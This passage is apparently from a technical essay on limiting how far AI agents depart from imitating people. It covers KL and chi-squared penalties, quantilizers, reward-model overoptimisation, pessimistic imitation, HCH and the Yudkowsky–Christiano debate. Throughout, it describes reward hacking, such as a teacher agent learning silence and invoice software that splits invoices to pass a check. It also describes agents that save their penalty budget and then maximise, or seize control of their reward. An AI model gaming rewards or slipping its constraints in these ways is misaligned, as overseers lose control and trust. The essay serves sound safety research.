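At α = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, but its limit there is the KL divergence. As α grows, the divergence gives more weight to the acts whose probability has risen by the largest factor. As α approaches infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of that factor. The table gives the divergence at several values of α for two versions of the invoice software, both of which split invoices about 1% of the time.

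| Order α | KL-penalised software, β = 2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| infinite | 4.9 | 4.6 |

By KL divergence, the quantilizer is much further from the clerk than the KL-penalised software is, because it clears nearly every invoice and she seldom does. At infinite order, the quantilizer is slightly closer to her, because it makes the exploit only 100 times as likely, compared with 137 times for the KL-penalised software. KL divergence gives more weight to doing something ordinary much more often, while the infinite-order measure can be large because a very rare action has become slightly more frequent in absolute terms.

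An agent that maximises its reward minus some multiple of the divergence behaves differently at each order. At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest factor by which the agent has raised any action's probability. Once it has made one action a hundred times as likely, it can do the same for others without increasing the penalty, so it raises all the best-scoring actions by the same factor and never takes the rest, as a quantilizer does. At order 1, it follows the exponential formula. Between order 1 and infinity, its behaviour lies between these two.

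A reply to the post covers orders below 1. At order 0, the penalty is zero as long as the agent gives some probability, however small, to everything the base policy might do. The agent can therefore maximise its reward almost all the time and imitate the human once in a million decisions. As the order rises from 0 to 1, the agent changes from this nearly pure maximiser to the policy given by the exponential formula. At any order above 0, the size of the multiple matters, as it does for the KL penalty. Engineers can therefore use the multiple to set how far the agent moves from imitation towards maximisation, and the order to set what kind of departures it makes on the way.

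Taylor then pointed out a problem that no choice of order solves. Suppose a person and a machine can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the machine can't do it the way the person does. When the machine tries to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it nearly always gets the puzzle wrong. Suppose engineers then use this imitation as the base policy and reward the machine for correct solutions.

Suppose the imitation solves one puzzle in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will then solve at most one in 10,000. To solve half of them, it needs a q of two in a million, which allows up to 500,000 times the imitation's hidden harm and so gives a very weak guarantee. A KL penalty is more permissive, since raising the success rate from one in a million to a half takes only about 6 nats. But it doesn't ensure that the machine solves puzzles as a person would, because the machine can still greatly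 amplify any odd way of filling in the grid that happens to work.

This is the block-stacking robot's problem with a reward added. The reward helps because it ranks a correct solution above a failure that looks human, but it can't determine which unusual ways of succeeding are acceptable. Taylor suggested that something like Christiano's game with Hugh, Arthur and Eva might be necessary after all, so that the human and the machine could find a method both could use.

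### Developers who drop the penalty

Developers of language models have faced a practical version of this problem. The KL-penalised language models that Cohen and colleagues described in 2024 had learned mostly from human preferences. In 2025, many developers began training models to reason at length, using programs to check the answers, and several published training methods without the KL penalty.

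*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original. A model learning to reason at length has to change a lot, so the restriction serves no purpose. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral AI, gives a more practical reason. The model drifted far from the reference model even with the penalty, and the benefit did not justify keeping a second copy in memory to compute the divergence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, adds that a learned reward model is reliable only near the outputs it was trained on, whereas a program that checks answers works equally well on any output. Ettinger and colleagues also left the penalty out of *Olmo 3*, and reported no overoptimisation or instability as a result.

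DeepSeek used a KL penalty to train its R1 reasoning model of January 2025. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report, from the end of that year, describes keeping the penalty but varying its strength by subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could work best.

These reasons make sense for a model that does mathematics, where a strange method that reaches the right answer does no harm, but they are weaker for an agent that makes payments or runs commands. A program can check whether an invoice is marked as cleared as reliably as it can check a sum, and the software that splits invoices would pass that check every time. Most of these recipes still limit how much the model can change in a single update, but they measure the change from the latest version of the model rather than from the original, so over thousands of updates the reward can still move the model far from the original.

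## When the penalty is measured against a model of the human

If engineers measure an agent's divergence from the human herself, an agent with a limited KL budget never does anything she would never do. In practice, they measure it from a model that predicts her behavior. Cohen and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) argue that the budget then no longer reliably controls a capable agent, even if the predictor is excellent.

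### Close to the predictor, far from the person

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances by which two villages that are each within a mile of the same church are at most two miles apart. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a person never takes an action that the predictor and the agent both take with probability 0.005. Her divergence from the predictor is 0.005 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from her is infinite. This matters only if the predictor gives some probability to a harmful action that the person would never take and the reward favours. The paper's main theorem explains why it often might.

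### Waiting for something new

The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that might be generating the human's actions and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. As the records come in, each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted them. The overall prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Nobody can run this procedure, because it would take unlimited computing power, but it is a standard mathematical model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

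According to the theorem, when something happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward and whose divergence from the predictor is bounded. The bound, in bits, is roughly the length of a program that describes the reward, the new event and how close to the maximum the policy should get, plus a constant for the code that searches for plans. It does not depend on how the human has behaved.

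For the invoice clerk, the proof runs as follows.

1. Take any program that fits her records. Write a second one that copies it until the first invoice in a new currency arrives, and from then on does whatever earns the highest score.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its starting weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until the new currency appears, the two programs make identical predictions. The records can't favour either, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
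4. Every program has a partner of this kind. When the invoice arrives, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is therefore on programs that expect the clerk to start maximising the score.
5. An agent that does start maximising the score diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, the predictor would give this behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and the agent could make it certain with a penalty of 13.9 nats. The real clerk would never do it, but the predictor has no evidence of that. Until the new currency appears, the agent can imitate the predictor without penalty and save its whole budget.

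How worrying this is depends on how Δ compares with the budget. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but writing those in an ordinary programming language would probably take at least several hundred bits. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee the agent a way to switch that uses 693 nats, far more than the budgets of 10 or 20 nats in their experiment. But an agent that departs from the predictor by an average of only 0.01 nats per token would use 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens, which isn't much for an agent on a long job.

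The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists. The policy leads to harm only if the agent is clever enough to find it and earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum forever. They think it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies like this could get an agent near-maximal reward permanently.

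### Why more records help so little

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem's limit, even though the predictor gets closer to the human as the records grow. More data helps only by using up the simple events. In the second month of a baby's life, many easily described things happen for the first time. In an adult's most recent month, probably few things happened for the first time, and those take longer to describe. As the records grow, the next new event therefore takes more bits to describe, and Δ rises.

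Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of records eventually overtakes it. Their proof relies on new events arising simply because time passes. The clerk's ten-millionth invoice is unprecedented whatever she has seen before, "the ten-millionth" is a short description, and there is always a larger round number to come.

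It would be odd to worry in practice about an agent that watched for round numbers, but Cohen and colleagues see a parallel in self-driving cars. These cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, even though their developers have enormous datasets.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether an agent could exploit an ordinary predictor, since real language models are not Solomonoff inductors. They used a version of Mistral AI's language model Mixtral that had only been pretrained. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy for the teacher. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. An engineer might choose such a reward in the hope that good teachers have happy students. The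 agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher left its turn blank, the student tended to do the same, and the classifier gave a blank reply a neutral score of 0.5. A delighted reply might score nearly 1, but it uses as many tokens as several blank exchanges, which together score more.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few blank turns. After that, silence added very little to the penalty, because Mixtral now gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also learned to put one line break between turns instead of two, which left room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make this second change or ensure that the student stayed silent, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move the conversation towards silence. The policy in the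 theorem likewise incurs a one-time penalty for switching to a simple pattern and little further penalty for continuing it.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget. Blank turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token had to fall. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

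They also had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. These are the results in the 2024 version of the paper, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

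More optimisation therefore made the teacher worse and simpler. This alone doesn't show that the predictor was at fault, because an agent penalised against real human behaviour could also fall silent if people did so often enough. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who remarks, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent's behaviour was probably further from people's than from Mixtral's. That seems likely, but it rests on a guess about the training data rather than a count.

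Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the agent's policy has a short description because "maximise the reward" is short. Silence probably did maximise the reward in the experiment, but it is simple because "say nothing" is easy to describe whatever the reward is. So the experiment did not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. Mixtral and the training process were also too weak to produce the full failure, in which an agent waits for an opportunity and then starts optimising, and the worst outcome was a teacher who seemed condescending. One of the four agents with a 10-nat budget never learned to earn much reward, and Cohen and colleagues left it out, so the results describe only the agents that optimised successfully.

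### When the reward is the problem

The silent teacher exploited two faults, a predictor that allowed silence and a reward that favoured it. A faulty reward can do damage even if the base policy copies the human perfectly. OpenAI researchers had measured this damage two years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied what happens to the outcome people care about as training raises a reward model's score.

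Collecting enough human judgements to answer this would have been very expensive, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, learned from most of its verdicts. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against one of the small models and watched the gold model's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed one of two curves:

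best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both formulas, α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small model's errors eventually pull it down. In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at 1 nat, rises to a peak of 1 at 4 nats (when n is about 150), falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats and reaches zero at 16. In general, the best-of-n formula predicts that the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak, while the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that it disappears at about 7.4 times.

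Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it at values up to 60,000. They found that a larger reward model lowers β, so the decline is gentler. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

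They give two main reasons why the curves bend. First, some of the score is noise. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, on average only half of any rise in the score is real. This slows the improvement but never reverses it. Second, the reward model misjudges responses unlike those it learned from, which causes the reversal. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, so it keeps rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

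Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty helps. With the penalty, the agent reached a higher score on the small reward model for the same divergence, but the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping it early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one method may be wrong for the other.

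The same kind of decline appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimisation and measures true quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

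### How much data a budget needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the base policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

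where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The second limit arises because the agent knows something only about responses that appear in a comparison. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of a large number of random draws is only slightly better than the best of a smaller number. With p = 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%.

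Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain did grow very slowly. For the smallest proxy model, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The square root had a clearer advantage with larger proxy models. They only selected from sampled responses or reweighted them, and have yet to test the rule by training a policy or with human judges.

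They advise setting the budget at about ln(pM) nats. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that is 12.6 nats, which is also enough to let the trained policy always do something that the base policy does once in 300,000 attempts. So a budget that makes the best use of the reward may be much too large to prevent rare disasters.

### Small chances of enormous rewards

Limiting how far the agent can deviate from the model of the human protects it from a faulty reward only if reaching high rewards requires a large deviation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward functions, the agent can reach high rewards with almost no deviation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

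They treat the reward as the true value of an outcome plus an error. Their result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare under the base policy. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks at least exponentially as x grows. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as the sizes of fortunes or earthquakes, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

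An agent can raise its average reward by about a point if it gets a reward of 100 one time in 100, or a reward of 10,000 one time in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The table gives the penalty for each plan when the base policy's chance of exceeding a reward t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Reward sought | How often the agent gets it | Cost with heavy tail, nats | Cost with light tail, nats |
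|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With the light tail, the agent's penalty is about 1 nat whatever strategy it uses. With the heavy tail, it can make the penalty as small as it likes by seeking rarer and larger rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, an agent can reach any average reward while keeping the penalty below any positive limit. If the high rewards come from errors, the agent's average reward can grow without limit while it does people no more good than the base policy.

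If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good outcomes can get, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate the independence assumption. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest the same, since the true score eventually fell.

Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when the optimiser instead chooses at random among the base policy's outcomes above some reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and is independent of the true value, the average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then be no more useful than imitation, and its limit on hidden harm would be far weaker.

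The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings with two models, and used one of the two to score 16,000 texts by a chat model. One model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but the other results looked much like a bell curve. They also used a search algorithm to find strings with unusually high scores. An agent that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. But these were two fairly small reward models, and rewards that come from the outside world, such as money, could easily have heavier tails.

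The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find one of these policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a weak penalty would more often increase both the reward and the divergence. The heavy-tail problem can't occur if the reward has an upper limit. The teacher's reward for each reply could never exceed 1, so heavy tails can't explain its silence. A mildly wrong reward and a predictor that gave silence too much probability were enough to cause it.

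### Changing the measure

Total variation distance penalizes rare acts even less than KL divergence does, so it doesn't help if the KL penalty on them is too small. Under total variation, moving 10 percentage points of probability onto an action adds a penalty of 0.1 whether the human takes that action 30% of the time or never. Under KL divergence, the penalty is 0.02 nats for raising an action from 30% to 40%, about 1.06 nats for raising it from one in a million to 10%, and infinite for raising it from zero. Because total variation penalizes a shift toward any action equally, an agent limited by it moves as much probability as the limit allows onto the highest-scoring action.

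Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

Making a rare act certain produces a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the act's rarity, while the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the rarity. For a one-in-a-million act, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999,999. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. An agent held to that limit can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million act to about 1%, compared with 38% under the corresponding KL limit.

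Laidlaw and colleagues base the proposal on their definition of a reasonable proxy. They argue that people choose a reward because, in familiar behaviour, it rises and falls with what they want. Among ordinary human drivers, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good reward for cars that help to regulate traffic. The definition therefore requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

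Under this definition, they prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty can be. If the reward has a finite standard deviation under the base policy, a chi-squared limit also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found, because the average reward can't rise by more than that standard deviation times √χ². The limit offers no such protection for heavy-tailed rewards that have no finite standard deviation.

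Their second change is to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take. On a cliff road, turning the wheel slightly too far for one second is a small difference in action, but it puts the car somewhere the human driver never goes. Kwa and colleagues note that this change does not solve the heavy-tail problem if the penalty still uses KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In every case, penalising differences in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions. In some of them, the action penalty was hard to tune because it either let the agent exploit the reward or kept it from improving much. Chi-squared divergence was less sensitive than KL divergence to the size of the penalty and often gave a higher true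 reward. Engineers can't compute these divergences exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated them by training a distinguisher to tell the two policies apart, which may miss some differences.

Chi-squared would also penalize the agent much more for exploiting a predictor's leftover probability, although Laidlaw and colleagues were working on a different problem. Suppose the predictor gives an act a probability of one in a million and the human would never do it. An agent with a chi-squared limit of 99 could still do it 1% of the time. No measure of distance from the predictor can contain the information that the human's own probability is zero.

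### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues solve this by changing the predictor. Their design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. That paper gave the first finite error bounds for an agent in a general environment, which may never reset after a mistake. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over all its models of the human. The *pessimistic imitator* keeps only the plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human what to do.

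Suppose the software has three models of how the clerk handles an invoice with a new account number, and the evidence so far gives them the weights shown.

| Model | Weight | Phones | Holds | Pays at once | Asks her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 92% | 8% | 0% | – |
| B | 25% | 84% | 14% | 2% | – |
| C | 5% | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Ordinary average | – | 88.4% | 10.1% | 1.5% | never |
| Pessimistic, A and B | – | 84% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
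| Pessimistic, all three | – | 60% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

A threshold, α, determines which models count as plausible. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. With α = 0.1, model C drops out because its weight is below the required 10%. With α = 0.04 it stays, and the software asks for help four times as often.

If the clerk never pays such invoices at once, model A is right and the ordinary average wrongly gives immediate payment a probability of 1.5%. A single strange model is enough to make an act possible in an average, and a reward-maximising agent could then increase its probability with very little divergence. The pessimistic imitator takes the minimum instead, so model A alone reduces the probability to zero and leaves the agent nothing to increase. The theorem's programs that predict the clerk will start maximising the score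 after some new event therefore do no harm, as long as the plausible set also contains a correct model of her.

If the correct model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the human is then never greater than its divergence from the imitator, so a budget is at least as strict when measured from the imitator as when measured from the human. If the human would never do something, an agent within any finite budget won't do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

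The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times that model's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million and the engineers accept a 1% chance of losing the correct model, α has to be below one in a hundred million. A threshold that low keeps many models in the set, and taking the minimum of their probabilities for each action may leave little probability for any action.

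As the human answers questions, the imitator discards bad models and asks less often. If its chance of asking at each decision is cubed, the sum of those cubes over all time is finite. If that sum were 5, the chance of asking could exceed 10% on at most 5,000 occasions. But the questions may never stop. A chance that fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 questions in the first million decisions. So the clerk would have to remain available, and the software would have to wait for her answers.

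When the plausible models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero, and the agent has to ask. A milder version of this problem affects agents with ordinary predictors. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that it arises when a model of the demonstrator predicts too little variance. Shifting the average size of a movement by 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty if the model's variance is 0.01, but 5 nats if it is 0.001. In experiments that reduced the variance step by step, the penalty terms exploded, training became unstable and the agents learned badly or not at all, even though the model's average prediction was no worse. An agent can therefore become useless if its predictor allows too little, as well as unsafe if it allows too much.

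Pessimism also limits how far an agent can go beyond people. A person might be delighted with a new malaria drug but would never have taken the steps that led to it. An agent that must avoid everything she might not do could never take those steps either. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit, expecting their approach to allow "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe but not claiming that it would let an agent reach its full potential.

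The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the imitator. The exact version has to weigh every possible program, as Solomonoff induction does. Good ordinary predictors take far less computation because training on log loss finds one model that fits the data well. The pessimistic imitator also needs the other models that fit the data, especially those whose predictions differ on cases nobody has seen. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no leading language model had been trained this way, and they called for a major industry effort to build one that was.

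Engineers could train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistake. If they all give a 1% chance to something the clerk would never do, the minimum is also 1%, and the guarantee fails without any disagreement that would prompt a question.

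Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use a related method to make agents cautious. They train a group of networks to estimate the reward and treat the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The agent then looks for a policy that does well even if the less favourable estimates are right. It behaved cautiously in each of their test tasks without being told what was dangerous. But the agent is uncertain about the reward rather than about what a human would do, so it does not have the pessimistic imitator's guarantee. It also depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong.

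## Simulating the human

The pessimistic imitator has to defer to the clerk whenever its models of her predict different actions, so she can never leave for good. If the engineers could simulate her, the software could consult the simulated clerk instead and give her as much time as she wanted. The engineers would then have to model how she reaches her decisions as well as what she decides.

### What a lookup table lacks

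Suppose the engineers store all 40,000 invoices the clerk has handled in a table, along with her decision on each. The table reproduces every recorded decision. Then an invoice arrives for an amount she has never seen, and the table has no entry for it.

Even a much larger table could not cover every case a clerk might face. If each invoice has 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible invoices, and she could in principle say what she would do with each. But her decisions also depend on what has happened recently, and there are about 10^60 possible sequences of ten such invoices. Any system that deals with new cases must therefore calculate its answers, though not necessarily the way she does.

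Prediction and simulation can give different results when engineers change the conditions under which a person thinks. If her records contain only decisions that took her about a minute, a predictor trained on them will still estimate what she does in a minute, even if it runs for an hour. A simulation of her thinking for an hour should reach the conclusion she would reach in that time, even if she would change her mind halfway through. It should also react as she would to an interruption or a colleague's note.

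In practice, prediction and simulation overlap. As Christiano pointed out, a predictor may plan internally to predict somebody who plans, so a very good predictor of the clerk might contain much of what a simulation needs. But training on her choices rewards the predictor only for matching them, so engineers can't assume that it reaches them the way she does.

### From impersonation to emulation

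The easiest way to simulate a person is to have a language model speak as her, either by describing her in a prompt or by training the model on her writing. The model can produce reasons as well as decisions, though the reasons may not be hers. Engineers can get closer to her behaviour by fitting a model to the choices people made in experiments.

The most detailed kind is *whole-brain emulation*, which would copy a brain's cells and connections and run the copy on a computer. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Simplified simulations of that wiring have reproduced some of the fly's feeding and grooming responses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. Nobody is close to emulating a person, whose brain has about 86 billion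 neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns, which an emulation would need to reproduce to think for more than a short time.

### A goal that an imagined person works out

The oldest detailed proposal for steering an AI with a simulated person is *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). It assumes something like an emulation but doesn't require anybody to run one. *Indirect normativity*, a term Christiano took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI its goal by describing a process that would work out the right goal, instead of stating the goal itself.

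A later essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, summarises the process. Engineers write down a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function (a score for possible outcomes) the person comes up with. The essay compares this to defining a number as "how many primes there are below 2^(2^100)". The definition is exact, and mathematicians can estimate the number well even though nobody could count that many primes. The AI would similarly have to estimate what the person would decide. It might be confident that she wouldn't want everybody dead even if it was unsure of the details.

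Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", and he did not consider it an adequate solution. He later acknowledged that an AI might become able to seize power before it could reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, to a lesser extent, that the definition depends on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike any who exist. Nobody has spent centuries thinking in an artificial environment, so we don't know whether a sensible person would remain sensible after doing so.

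### A clerk who can consult herself

In 2016, Christiano described HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each of her questions exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, without limit. This arrangement doesn't require anybody to think for centuries. The researcher Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), explained it as one way to define a good answer, namely what a person would say if she had more time to think and more resources.

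In the example of the £4,800 invoice with the new account number, the clerk can ask questions of simulated copies of herself, and those copies can ask questions of further copies, which must answer without asking anyone else. Every copy can read the firm's files.

1. The clerk at the top has to decide whether to pay. She asks one copy whether the firm received the goods, and another whether the supplier has really changed banks.
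2. The copy with the question about the goods asks what the firm ordered and what the warehouse signed for. Two more copies look, and each reports 40 chairs. She passes up the answer that the goods arrived.
3. The copy with the question about the bank asks who sent notice of the change and whether the telephone number on it matches the files. Her two copies report that the sender's address is one letter different from the supplier's usual one, and that the number is new. She answers that the notice is probably fraudulent.
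4. The clerk at the top concludes that the firm owes the money but shouldn't send it to this account. She decides to phone the supplier on the old number.

That takes seven copies. If each copy asked ten questions and the tree had six levels below the top, it would contain 1,111,111 copies. No copy would need to think for more than an hour, but together they would do nearly 127 years of thinking.

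Engineers can approximate HCH by training a model on the answers the clerk gives when she can consult the model. The usual scheme, *iterated amplification*, works in rounds. A first model learns to predict her unaided answers. She then answers harder questions with help from several copies of that model, and a second model learns to predict those answers. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. Christiano suspected that a system made of such predictions would be less capable than the predictor underneath it. He thought a version that instead maximised the clerk's rating of each answer probably could match that predictor, but it would bring back an agent optimising against a person's judgement.

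Copies that come from a predictor may also contradict each other. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives the example of an AI that doesn't know a man's favourite colour. If the AI assigns 60% to blue and 40% to green, and samples each copy independently, two copies will name different colours 48% of the time. In effect, the tree consists of many slightly different people rather than one. Disagreement about colours is harmless, but the copies might also disagree about how much risk to take with the firm's money.

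### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky liked the idea of building on imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. He didn't believe amplification would preserve that trustworthiness, and he and Christiano debated his reasons in writing.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. A staff of kind people could carry out the steps of a computer program without knowing what the program was for, and their kindness would not influence what it did. The invoice tree avoids this because the clerk at the top understands every answer she receives. Yudkowsky worried about questions that no copy could understand in the time available. He imagined copies who begin the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening and are then switched off. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation,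 an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He thought they could do it only by operating a larger algorithm that none of them understood, and he saw no reason why that algorithm would share their values.

Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that a system made of aligned parts is always aligned. He thought that particular optimisation pressures make systems misaligned. He hoped to start with weak agents that contained no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. He agreed that the copies could end up running a harmful optimiser, and that the plan would then fail. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by trying simple tasks.

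Yudkowsky also doubted that anybody could obtain good enough copies. He thought it would be easier to build a program that beat a great Go player than one that imitated him so well that scholars couldn't tell the difference. A system able to copy a person exactly would need all her abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be smarter than anyone alive, and its developers would already need a way to control it. The developers could settle for copies that people can't tell from the original, but that would give no protection against differences people can't detect, such as the hidden message in the cat drawing.

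Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a more capable overseer to examine how a weaker system arrived at its answers, and he wanted methods for finding the situations in which that system would behave worst. The copies could then make many mistakes without doing anything dangerous. He regarded both the oversight and the search for worst cases as hard, unsolved problems, and said a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

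Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's earlier suggestion of training a million varied predictors and checking them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed, to remove the dishonest ones. He said this would make the system a million times slower than its competitors. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be hopeless, and thought that even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. By then he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors and preferred other methods. At the end of the exchange, he called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties but argued that most would also arise in any other approach to alignment.

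### Centaur

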